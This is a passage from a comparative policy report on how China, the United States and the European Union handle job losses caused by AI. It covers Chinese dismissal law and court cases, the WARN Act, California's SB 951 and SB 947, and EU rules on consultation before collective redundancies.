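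Cai favors covering nearly everyone because, as AI spreads, it becomes harder to tell which skills will keep a person in work, or whether someone is unemployed because of personal circumstances or changes in the whole economy. With broad benefits, officials would not have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. But these benefits would cost far more than support for a narrow group and would face Xi's objection. Study Times published Cai's ideas prominently, so they are open to discussion within the party, but the government has not adopted a basic income.

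### Promoting AI while softening its effects

After the AI+ opinions came out, people told Sheehan it seemed odd for a leadership that fears mass job losses to set ambitious targets for the technology that may cause them. Scanlon expects the aims of spreading AI and avoiding job losses to conflict more and more, and thinks fear of unrest may slow AI in China more than many people in Washington assume.

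Officials reply that AI creates jobs as well as removing them, so policy should encourage job creation and watch for job losses. An NDRC official made roughly this argument at a press conference that Tu described. Zhu Yonghua compares the economy to a train that is speeding up, and says employment-friendly development means making sure that nobody falls off, not slowing AI until everyone catches up. In *一财社论：先立后破*, an editorial for the business news outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaozhong (2026) also denies that the guidelines are a conservative brake on technology, and describes their approach as building the new before breaking the old.

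The train comparison is incomplete because the guidelines also call on officials to control the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. But promoting AI and slowing parts of its spread can be consistent if most of the harm comes early and most of the benefits come later. The researchers Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo report that most studies expect roughly this pattern, according to Guo. AI is already creating some new demand for workers. Xinhua reported that new AI-related job advertisements on the recruitment platform Maimai rose by about 789 percent in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The percentage does not show how many jobs there were, or whether a dismissed claims handler could do them.

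Liu Xiaozhong goes further, arguing that people fear AI largely because they have not learned to work with it. A survey by Tencent and Fudan University casts doubt on this. Of the 6,691 people who took part in both rounds, 54.3 percent felt uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job, and 62.0 percent feared losing out to someone who used AI better. Zhuang Jiachi (2026) reports in *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* that skilled users scored 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety and beginners 60.5, although the skilled users were also more confident about adapting. Teaching people to use AI may therefore help them keep their jobs, but it may not make them feel safe.

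The official reply also gives little guidance on what to do when the aims conflict in a particular project. The AI+ opinions give officials percentages and dates for the spread of devices and agents, but no comparable limit on job losses. Local governments already have to attract business while enforcing labour law, a conflict that the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee has linked to widespread violations of workers' rights. Mayors who want AI companies to invest in their cities now have another reason to overlook such violations.

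## How Chinese labour law treats dismissals caused by AI

The guidelines leave dismissals to the Labour Contract Law, which China's legislature passed in 2007 and amended in 2012, without AI in mind. The law lists the grounds on which an employer may end a contract without the worker's consent. An employer that dismisses someone without a valid ground owes double the normal severance pay. Disputes over AI have mostly been about whether replacing a person with software counts as one of those grounds.

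### The grounds for dismissal

Under Article 40 of China's Labor Contract Law, an employer may dismiss a worker if a major change in the "objective circumstances" (客观情况) on which the two sides based the contract makes it impossible to perform. The employer must first have tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker, and must then give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages instead (China Justice Observer, *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)*, bilingual text).

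Article 41 covers larger cuts, of at least 20 people or at least 10 percent of the workforce. It accepts four kinds of reason:

- reorganisation under the bankruptcy law
- serious difficulties in the business
- a switch to other products, a "major technological innovation" (重大技术革新) or a new way of operating, if the employer still needs to cut staff after changing employment contracts
- another major change in economic circumstances that makes the contracts impossible to perform

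At least 30 days before the cuts, the employer must explain the situation to the union or the whole staff and hear their views. It must also report its plan to the local labour department, though the article gives the department no explicit power to reject it. When choosing whom to keep, the employer must give priority to people with open-ended or long fixed-term contracts and to sole earners who support a child or an elderly relative. If it hires again within six months, it must tell the people it dismissed and prefer them over equally suitable applicants.

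Employers cannot use either article to dismiss certain workers, including women who are pregnant or nursing, people on medical leave, and people with 15 years' service who are less than five years from retirement.

An employer does not need any of these grounds if the worker agrees to leave, but it still owes severance if it proposed the departure. It can also let a fixed-term contract expire, though it usually owes severance.

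### What a dismissal costs

Severance is one month's wages for each year of service. A final part-year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's wages. A month's wages means the worker's average monthly wage over the 12 months before the dismissal. The sums below are for a worker with six years' service who earns 10,000 yuan (about $1,450) a month.

| How the employer ends the contract | Calculation | Total |
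|---|---|---|
| Lawfully, with 30 days' notice | 6 × 10,000 | 60,000 yuan |
| Lawfully under Article 40, with a month's pay instead of notice | 60,000 + 10,000 | 70,000 yuan |
| Unlawfully | 2 × 60,000 | 120,000 yuan |

The law caps severance only for people who earn more than three times the local average wage. Their severance is based on three times that average and covers at most 12 years. If the local average is 10,000 yuan, the worker in the table is far below the cap. A manager on 40,000 yuan with 15 years' service would get 12 × 30,000, or 360,000 yuan, instead of 600,000 without the cap.

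When courts award compensation for an unlawful dismissal, they subtract what the employer has already paid. If the worker in the table received 60,000 yuan on leaving and later proves that the dismissal was unlawful, the employer owes another 60,000 yuan. The worker can ask for the job back instead, and the employer must agree unless the contract can no longer be performed.

### The Beijing map-maker

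Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and abolished Liu's department. At the end of the year it dismissed Liu under Article 40. Liu claimed double severance, and the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G.

Arbitrators ruled for Liu, the company sued, and a trial court and an appeal court each reached the same result, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). News reports often give only part of this history. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reported that Liu won through arbitration, while *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) credited a court. Beijing's labour bureau published the dispute on 26 December 2025 in a list of model arbitration cases, which is probably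 why many accounts leave out the courts.

The arbitrators relied on local guidance that defines a major change as one the two sides could not have foreseen when they signed the contract. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) gives the examples of natural disasters and of relocations and shutdowns forced by a change in law or policy. The company had chosen AI in order to compete, so the arbitrators treated the switch as an ordinary business risk that it could not pass on to Liu. The company also failed to prove that it had tried to agree new terms.

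This reasoning stretches the meaning of "foreseeable", since hardly anyone signing a contract in 2009 would have expected AI to take over map-making. The decision makes more sense as a rule about who should bear the risk of new technology. The arbitrators placed that risk on the company because the company decides when to adopt the technology.

### The Hangzhou supervisor

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 to check AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month. In early 2025, after AI had taken over much of this work, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent pay cut. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract. It offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou sought more and won at arbitration, in the district court and in the Hangzhou Intermediate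 People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026.

The intermediate court ruled that a major change usually means something like a merger or relocation, and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reported that the judge, Shi Guoqiang, found that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. The court also considered the transfer offer unreasonable because the pay cut was too large. According to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, the court advised companies to train people for more skilled work before transferring them to other jobs at the same level, and to cover extra costs such as a longer commute.

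Zhou's award was more than 260,000 yuan. Double severance would account for at most 150,000 yuan of this, based on less than three years' service at 25,000 yuan a month. Sixth Tone also mentions compensation for "related losses". Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* calls the award "extra compensation", which suggests it came on top of the company's first offer, but the other reports do not confirm this.

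### What employers have failed to prove

A later case shows what evidence courts look for. A company in Guangzhou dismissed a graphic designer named Wei after it began using AI drawing tools. The company told the court that it had orally offered Wei a recently created job for a designer who handles whole projects, but it could not prove this. Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026) reports that the only documented talks were about severance. Wei had already received about 41,000 yuan and won another 35,000.

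A company in Yantai, Shandong province, replaced a cashier named Kang with financial software. It had judged Kang unsuitable for other posts before discussing them with Kang. The company's union objected in writing. The court found no proof that the software made it necessary to abolish the post, and noted that other people still worked in the finance department. Kang won a further 78,000 yuan, the local news site 水母网 reported in November 2026.

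Companies lost these cases partly because they were careless. An employer that offered a comparable job at similar pay, kept records and provided training would have a stronger defence. It would still have to show that adopting AI was a major change in objective circumstances, which would be difficult under the Beijing arbitrators' reasoning.

The Guangzhou judge, Chen Shiyuan, left employers more room to defend such dismissals. Chen told Workers' Daily that there is no blanket answer, and that courts must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. A translation agency might argue that all its competitors had adopted AI and that it would have gone bankrupt if it had not done the same. In the Beijing case, however, competitive pressure did not help the employer.

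### Did China ban AI layoffs?

The trade unions' news site 中工网 says in *AI出现了“我”就要被失业？* (2026) that adopting AI is not a legal ground for layoffs. Swezey's headline suggests the same. The Hangzhou court encouraged this reading in a separate statement, cited by Swezey, which said that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss employees or cut their pay because of technological progress.

The employers in all four cases relied on Article 40, but Article 41 expressly names major technological innovation as a ground for larger cuts. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that replacement by AI belongs under Article 41. In Zhou Qian's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), Shen notes that lawmakers listed technological innovation as a reason for mass layoffs but not for dismissing an individual. Taylor Wessing also names Article 41 as a lawful option for employers.

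On Shen's reading, the law would protect workers better when a company replaces one or a few of them with AI than when it replaces many. A company with 400 employees could use Article 41 to replace 20 of them, but not five, because five people fall below both thresholds. To dismiss the five, it would need either their consent or Article 40, which the courts have so far refused to apply.

Few employers have tried to justify AI layoffs under Article 41. Yu Yue, a lawyer whom Zhou Qian interviewed, blames unclear standards, a strict procedure and high costs. These problems predate the current wave of AI. In *六省市经济性裁员案调研报告*, the law firm Guantao analysed 175 disputes over mass layoffs between 2014 and 2017 and called on lawmakers to clarify the grounds for layoffs, how to count the employees laid off, and what happens if an employer fails to report its plan. It is therefore uncertain whether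 a court would accept the purchase of ordinary office software as a "major technological innovation".

The published rulings also have less force than a precedent in England or the United States, where lower courts must follow higher ones. Chinese authorities publish model cases (典型案例) to show how they want similar disputes decided. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* explains that the Supreme People's Court uses them to make judgments more consistent, even though China does not have a common-law system. The model cases on AI come from local courts and a city labour bureau. A Beijing lawyer whom Stephen G. cites expects Liu's case to guide arbitrators in the capital and perhaps influence those in other provinces, especially in the north.

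Judges and arbitrators can still disagree. In Guangzhou, arbitrators accepted the company's argument and rejected Wei's claim, but two courts later ruled in Wei's favour, according to Li Guijie's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026).

Judging by the rulings, an employer that dismisses someone under Article 40 merely because AI is cheaper will probably lose if the worker sues. This is narrower than a ban on dismissals caused by AI. An employer that loses usually has to pay money but does not have to take the worker back, and the reports on all four cases mention only compensation.

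### Do workers bring cases?

Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, says Chinese law protects employees more than German or American law in some respects. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce the law rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Both spoke to the American broadcaster NPR for *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Michigan Public, 2026).

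Enforcement depends heavily on workers' willingness to file claims. They must go to arbitration before they can sue, and the employer can then appeal through two courts. Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year, Tianjin Radio reported in *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026). Stephen G. found many users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, arguing that most employees never file because the process is tedious and future employers might hold it against them. Some added that a company has little to lose, since at worst it pays the severance it already owed.

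This last point is legally wrong, because a company owes double severance for an unlawful dismissal, but the critics are right that the incentive is weak. Suppose a company pays the worker in the table nothing at first. It saves 60,000 yuan if the worker gives up, and pays 60,000 more than normal severance if the worker sues and wins. Leaving aside legal fees, the company saves money as long as fewer than half of its dismissed workers claim successfully.

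It is not known whether the real share is below half. Courts in Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, 61.68 percent more than the year before, according to a court white paper cited by Sixth Tone. This suggests that workers in at least one large city are willing to challenge their employers. But the figure covers all kinds of labour disputes, and it does not show how many dismissed workers never brought a case or how many of the others won. Workers won all four AI cases, but officials pick model cases for the lesson they teach, so these wins are weak evidence of a typical worker's chances.

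Besides leaving posts unfilled, companies can avoid the dismissal rules by using short contracts or hiring through labour agencies, as Stephen G. points out. But a worker who has completed two fixed terms can usually demand an open-ended contract, and the law restricts agency workers to temporary, auxiliary or substitute posts.

### The insurer's options

If the insurer dismisses 120 of its 400 employees individually under Article 40, it will probably lose any case that reaches court. This is because it chose to buy the software, and the employees' teams will keep operating without them, much as the finance department in Yantai did.

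Article 41 suits the plan better, because 120 people are well above both thresholds. The insurer would first have to offer other work where it could, then explain the cuts to the union or the staff and report its plan to the labour department. The 30-day wait alone would take up the month in which the insurer wanted to finish. The cuts could not include anyone who is pregnant, on medical leave or close to retirement after long service. If the insurer hired 15 people within six months to check the AI system's decisions, it would have to tell the dismissed claims handlers about the jobs and choose them over equally suitable applicants. A court might still decide that claims software is not a major technological innovation.

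If the 120 workers had each worked there for six years and earned 10,000 yuan a month, lawful severance would cost 7.2 million yuan (about $1 million). If every dismissal were unlawful and every worker claimed, the cost would double to 14.4 million. The insurer would save the same amount in wages in one year, before paying for the software. Chinese law can therefore delay the plan and make it more expensive, but an insurer that expects the software to work for several years still has good reason to go ahead.

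The insurer would probably first try to pay the workers to leave by agreement. It could offer each of them 80,000 yuan, which is more than lawful severance but less than the 120,000 they might win in court. A worker who needs money now and doubts their chances might well accept. The insurer would then need no legal ground for dismissal, and no judge would have to decide whether AI was a good enough reason.

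## The American approach of notice, disclosure and measurement

In almost every American state, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. The law forbids dismissing workers because of their race or union activity, but not because the employer has bought software to replace them. Federal law does not require severance pay. If the insurer with 400 employees were American, it would not have to convince a judge that AI justified dismissing 120 of them, though it might have to in China. It might only have to warn them and, in a few states, disclose that AI was the cause.

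### The case for leaving adoption to companies

President Donald Trump's administration said in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that it expects AI to raise productivity, create new industries and help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it".

Suppose the insurer's software halves the cost of settling a claim. If insurers compete, premiums fall, and customers spend their savings on other things, which creates jobs at other companies. An official reviewing the insurer's project would see the 120 jobs at risk but not the jobs created elsewhere. On this view, officials who judge projects by the losses they can see will hold back too many useful ones. Cai Fang also starts from the fact that companies do not capture all the benefits of creating jobs, but he concludes that the state should step in.

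Supporters also value a labour market in which people change jobs quickly. In a typical month of 2025, American employers hired about 5 million people and laid off fewer than 2 million, according to the Labor Department's survey of job openings. Employers may hesitate to hire people they would find it hard to dismiss, and workers who stay for years in a shrinking occupation may find it harder to leave later. But the argument is weaker if AI reduces hiring more than it increases layoffs, as early evidence suggests, because dismissed workers would have fewer jobs to move to.

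The third argument is that governments should measure the problem before they intervene. Business leaders disagree widely about its size. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects AI to replace half of all white-collar workers, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia expects it mainly to help them, according to *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. GovAI says governments could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without help by preparing too little.

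People may lose their jobs while government waits for data. Eloise Gómez Reyes, the California state senator who wrote SB 951, argued for collecting data sooner for this reason. Without it, she said, government can respond "only after workers have already lost their livelihoods".

### What the Trump administration has done

In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI. Under that order, the Labor Department had published voluntary advice for employers to retrain workers whose jobs AI affects. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to expand AI teaching in schools and AI-related apprenticeships.

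The action plan added a research hub on AI and work at the Labor Department. It also called for the government's statistical agencies to study AI's effects using data they already collect, so companies would have no new duty to report. The plan suggested that the department use funds it already controls to pay for rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. The administration and China's State Council both promised training without creating a new entitlement to it, but only the State Council asked officials to assess job losses when they review AI projects.

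The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In September 2026 he announced that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported. The next day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work and said the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership".

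### Who gets 60 days' notice

The main federal protection is the WARN Act, which Congress passed in 1988 after years of factory closures. It requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff qualifies if, within 30 days, at least 500 full-time employees at a single site lose their jobs, or at least 50 do and they make up at least 33 percent of the site's full-time workforce.

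This rule would not apply to the insurer. Its 120 dismissals exceed 50 but make up only 30 percent of its 400 employees, and it would have to dismiss 132 to reach 33 percent. Employers must also give notice when they shut a whole site or operating unit and at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs. That rule does not apply either, because the insurer is cutting jobs across several teams that will all continue. If it had instead closed a separate claims department made up of those 120 employees, they would probably have been entitled to notice.

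Under the WARN Act, separate groups of layoffs within 90 days count together unless the employer shows that they had different causes. If the software worked better than expected and the insurer dismissed 12 more people two months later, the total would reach 132, and the insurer would have owed all of them notice.

States can set lower thresholds. California's version of the law, Cal-WARN, covers the insurer because it has no percentage test. New York's version has a percentage test that excludes the insurer.

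| | Federal WARN Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 full-time employees | 75 employees at the site | 50 full-time employees in the state |
| Notice | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Mass layoff within 30 days | 50 people who are 33% of the site, or 500 people | 50 people | 25 people who are 33% of the site, or 250 people |
| Does it cover 120 of 400? | No | Yes | No |

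The federal law allows shorter notice after a natural disaster or because of business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. It also allows shorter notice if a company about to close was trying to raise money to stay open and notice would have deterred lenders. The insurer would find it hard to argue that its own software purchase was unforeseeable. A call centre might have a better case if its largest client suddenly cancelled its contract and switched to AI. California's law has no exception for unforeseen circumstances.

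An employer that ignores the law pays about as much as one that obeys it, because the back pay it owes roughly matches the wages it would have paid during the notice period. If the 120 claims handlers in California earned $1,200 a week, 60 days' wages would come to about $1.2 million. The insurer could also face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an employer avoids this penalty if it pays the workers within three weeks of ordering the layoff.

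An employer that wants people gone at once can therefore skip the notice and pay them for the 60 days. The workers get the money but lose the chance to look for a new job while still employed, and the state gets no warning. Workers in California can also sue for the money, and a court may make the employer pay their legal fees.

### California's SB 951

SB 951 does not give workers more notice. It adds information about AI to notices that employers already owe under Cal-WARN. The new duty applies if AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), such a notice must begin with a sentence identifying it as a notice of technology displacement, and must give:

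- the number, occupation and location of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category or type of AI system or other technology

The insurer could comply by reporting that a document-reading AI system would check claims against policies and propose payments in place of 120 claims handlers. It would not have to name the product or its maker, which the June version of the bill would have required.

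Harder cases will depend on the meaning of "substantial part", which the law does not define. If the insurer had also lost a big customer and would have dismissed 50 of the 120 anyway, the software would still account for 70 of the job losses, more than half, and the insurer would probably have to disclose it. If the software accounted for only 15, the insurer could plausibly leave AI out of the notice.

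The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the notices and add up, every quarter, the job losses that employers report as technological. This gives workers very little they can use against their employer. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by the employment law firm Littler, SB 951 does not change Cal-WARN's thresholds, notice period or penalties. It also has no separate penalty for an employer that gives notice on time but does not mention AI, so a court may have to decide whether such a notice is valid.

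Reports differ on when SB 951 takes effect. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, gives July 2027, but that is the start date of SB 947, a different law that Newsom signed on the same day. SB 951 does not appear to set its own start date. If it doesn't, it would take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's general rule.

### What the legislature took out

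Reyes began with a much stronger bill. An early version, examined in *SB 951* (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, April 2026), would have created a separate law on technological displacement. Legislators removed most of its new rights over the following months.

| | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days, later 60 | 60 days |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less | 50 employees at a site |
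| Other jobs at the same company | Right to bid first, if the employer had more than 100 workers | No such right |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Only with a substantiated reason | No new limit |
| Permanent end to hiring for an occupation | Employer must notify the state | State must write one report |

In June the bill covered only layoffs that AI caused "in whole", so almost any employer could have avoided it by pointing to a second cause. The Assembly committee proposed adding "or in substantial part", and this change made the law broader.

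The last row of the table matters most for young workers. Under the earlier versions, an employer that permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI would have had to notify the state, even if it dismissed no one. These notices could have revealed entry-level jobs that employers had stopped filling. The requirement was still in the bill on 20 August, when RCRC, an association of rural counties, objected to it in its *Bill of the Week* (2026). RCRC wanted the legislature to exempt public agencies and complained that the state would publish the notices.

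The enacted law replaces this duty with a requirement that the department report to the legislature by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring in different industries and regions. The law lists four possible topics, including recommendations for a notice rule, but the department has to cover only one, so it could summarise existing research and leave out the notice rule.

Companies using AI may also shrink their workforce through attrition or gradual restructuring, which may not trigger Cal-WARN even if many jobs eventually disappear (Reuters, 2026). The insurer could dismiss its 120 claims handlers in three groups of 40, each more than 30 days after the last, and never reach the threshold of 50. This would take about nine weeks, roughly as long as giving notice, so the main benefit to the insurer would be staying off a public list of companies that replaced people with AI.

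In May 2026 Newsom issued an executive order on preparing for AI disruption. Young (2026), in *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?*, took the order as a sign that further changes to Cal-WARN might follow.

### When AI chooses whom to dismiss

SB 947 covers software that helps decide which workers to discipline or dismiss, while SB 951 covers software that takes over their work. An employer could break one law without the other applying. For example, a warehouse that fires a packer because an algorithm scored the packer as too slow has not automated the packer's job.

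From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the employer must drop the system's recommendation if the reviewer cannot corroborate it. The employer must also tell the worker that it used the system, and the worker can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

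The law covers employers of any size, but workers cannot sue under it. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors enforce it, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. The commissioner can seek a $500 penalty and have a worker reinstated. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

Under SB 947, if the Californian insurer used software to rank its claims handlers and dismissed the lowest 120, a manager would have to check those choices. The manager could correct unfair rankings, but 120 people would still lose their jobs, because SB 947 does not limit how many people an employer replaces.

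California has gone further in a few occupations. Newsom signed laws in September that prohibit the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school employees to be people, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which campaigned for many of the measures. Another law requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. A further law, listed in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), prohibits lawyers from handing core legal work over to AI entirely.

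These rules protect jobs more directly than anything in China's October guidelines, which do not ban replacing any particular group of workers. But legislators justified several of the rules partly by the quality of the service, and most of the jobs covered are in public education or licensed professions. A claims handler at a private insurer, for example, has no similar protection. The customer service rule might save some jobs answering phones, though a company could comply with a small team if few customers ask for a person.

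### New York and Connecticut

In December 2026, Newsweek counted three states that require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs: California, New York and Connecticut. New York acted first, in 2025, when its labour department added a question about AI to the form that employers file under the state's WARN law. Giella reported that after a year no employer had named AI as a cause.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". California has tried to avoid this by writing the duty into a statute and asking for details of the jobs and the technology. The employer in either state is still the first to judge whether AI was the cause.

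Under Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, employers that file WARN notices must disclose whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. They must also tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Because the layoff disclosure rule applies to employers filing WARN notices, it presumably does not cover layoffs too small to require one. The insurer's 120 dismissals would then go unreported in Connecticut, as they would in New York.

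### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, want nationwide disclosure. Their bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions on 5 November 2025. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version on 19 June 2026.

The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The requirement would apply even to layoffs too small to trigger the WARN Act. The bill would also collect information on hiring and retraining, and the Senate version would count jobs that a company leaves unfilled because of AI. The reports could therefore reveal all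 three ways of losing work to AI, if companies reported honestly. The bill might still not cover the insurer, because 400 employees is probably too few for it to count as a major company.

The bill's sponsors support it for different reasons. Horsford, a Democrat from Nevada, accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out". Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, stresses that Congress does not yet know when or how much AI will change work. Hawley cites forecasts that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The bill may have support from both parties because people who disagree about how much harm AI will do can still agree to measure it.

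The other five bills in GovAI's review deal mostly with training and research:

- the AI Workforce Training Act
- the Economy of the Future Commission Act
- the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act
- the AI Workforce PREPARE Act
- the Workforce of the Future Act

The six bills include pilot projects, grants and tax credits for employers that train their staff. GovAI doubts that such programmes could grow fast enough if AI removed jobs more quickly than earlier technologies did. It also sees a need for measures that Congress has yet to provide, such as stronger unemployment insurance, support that expands automatically as job losses rise, and plans for an extreme scenario in which AI transforms the whole labour market.

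The disclosure bill was still pending in December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Business objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of the cost of complying and the risk of penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, complained that the 90-day version of SB 951 went beyond existing notice standards. It supports transparency about AI in principle, but wants flexible rules that focus on the uses with the greatest impact. SHRM also warned that detailed rules could delay useful technology, in response to another California bill that would have required notice when employers use AI to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

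The objection about cost is weaker against the final SB 951. An employer that already has to write a notice to 50 or more people must add a few facts that it should know, since it presumably worked out which jobs the software would replace before buying it. The state's costs are larger. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) records the Employment Development Department's estimate that an earlier version would need $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, which is small for a state of about 39 million people.

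More seriously, public disclosure discourages honesty. A company that admits to replacing people with AI may face bad publicity and trouble with its remaining staff, while one that blames weak demand attracts less attention. The figures could therefore be too low and make the most candid companies look like the worst employers. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking a sample of notices against company records or keeping individual reports confidential. But SB 951 does not provide for audits, and publication is one of its main purposes.

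Unions want more than disclosure. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, called the new laws a beginning. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, said working people still need a say in how companies develop and use AI. Neither SB 951 nor the disclosure bill in Congress would give them that say, because an employer can comply with both without discussing the decision with anyone.

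### Sharing the gains

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the government to change who profits from AI. In an October 2025 report, he warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The figure is weak evidence, because Sanders's staff produced it by asking ChatGPT how far technology could replace workers in each occupation. By December 2026 Sanders was calling AI a national emergency.

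The report's proposals do not depend on the exact number. Sanders called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and laws giving employees a share of company profits and seats on boards. Workers would then gain free time and income from higher productivity, even if companies needed less of their labour.

A tax on replacing workers would run into the same difficulty as SB 951, since someone would have to decide which job losses AI caused. Companies would also have more reason to hide the cause if admitting it cost them money. A shorter working week avoids this problem because it would apply whether or not AI had affected a job. But cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay raises the cost of each hour of labor by 25 percent, which would give an insurer another reason to buy the software.

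## The European Union's approach of consulting workers before job cuts

An employer in the European Union may dismiss people because software now does their work. Before dismissing many at once, it must explain the plan to their representatives and consult them on ways to avoid the dismissals or soften the effects. This consultation must happen while the employer can still change the plan. The American WARN Act requires employers to announce layoffs but not to discuss them with workers.

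Most of these rules are in directives, which set only minimum standards, so a worker's rights vary a lot between the 27 member states. Germany's rules are among the strongest.

### The case for hearing workers first

EU lawmakers accept that companies have to restructure. In the preamble to a 2002 directive, they described timely consultation of workers as a precondition for restructuring successfully.

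One argument for consultation is that workers know things managers don't. The insurer's managers know what the claims software costs and how it did in trials, but the claims handlers know which claims only look simple, and they might warn that the software will perform poorly after a big storm. If they raise this early enough, the insurer might cut 80 jobs instead of 120. A Chinese official assessing the same project would rely mainly on the company's own account.

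Consultation also lets workers bargain over who pays for the change. Negotiated severance and retraining shift some of the social cost that concerned Cai Fang back to the company. The two sides can fit the terms to the business, and no official has to judge whether the software is worthwhile.

Limited evidence suggests that consulting workers need not make technology less productive. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German companies, where consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is small, and better job quality does not help workers who lose their jobs.

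### Collective redundancies

The Council of the European Union let each member state choose between two definitions of collective redundancies in its 1998 directive.

| Period | Workers normally at the site | Smallest number of dismissals covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21–99 | 10 |
| 30 days | 100–299 | 10% of the workforce |
| 30 days | 300 or more | 30 |
| 90 days | Any number | 20 |

The first three rows together form one definition, and the last row is the other. The insurer's 120 dismissals far exceed both thresholds but fall short of the 33 percent test in the American WARN Act.

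Staying below the threshold by spreading out the dismissals is also harder than in California, where it would take the insurer about nine weeks. Under the 30-day definition, the insurer could dismiss at most 29 people every 30 days and would need about four months. Under the 90-day definition, it could dismiss at most 19 people every 90 days and would need about a year and a half. Agreed departures that the employer initiated also count toward the threshold, provided there are at least five actual redundancies.

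Once the directive applies, the employer has to go through several steps:

1. It starts consultations "in good time", while it is still contemplating the redundancies.
2. It tells the representatives in writing why it wants to cut jobs, how many and which kinds of workers would go, over what period, and how it would choose them and calculate any extra payments.
3. It discusses how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and how to help those affected, for example through retraining. Both sides must aim for an agreement.
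4. It notifies a public authority, and the representatives can send the authority their own comments.
5. It waits at least 30 days before the dismissals take effect, unless national law lets the authority shorten the wait. Countries can also let the authority extend it to 60 days or more.

If the talks fail, the employer can still go ahead.

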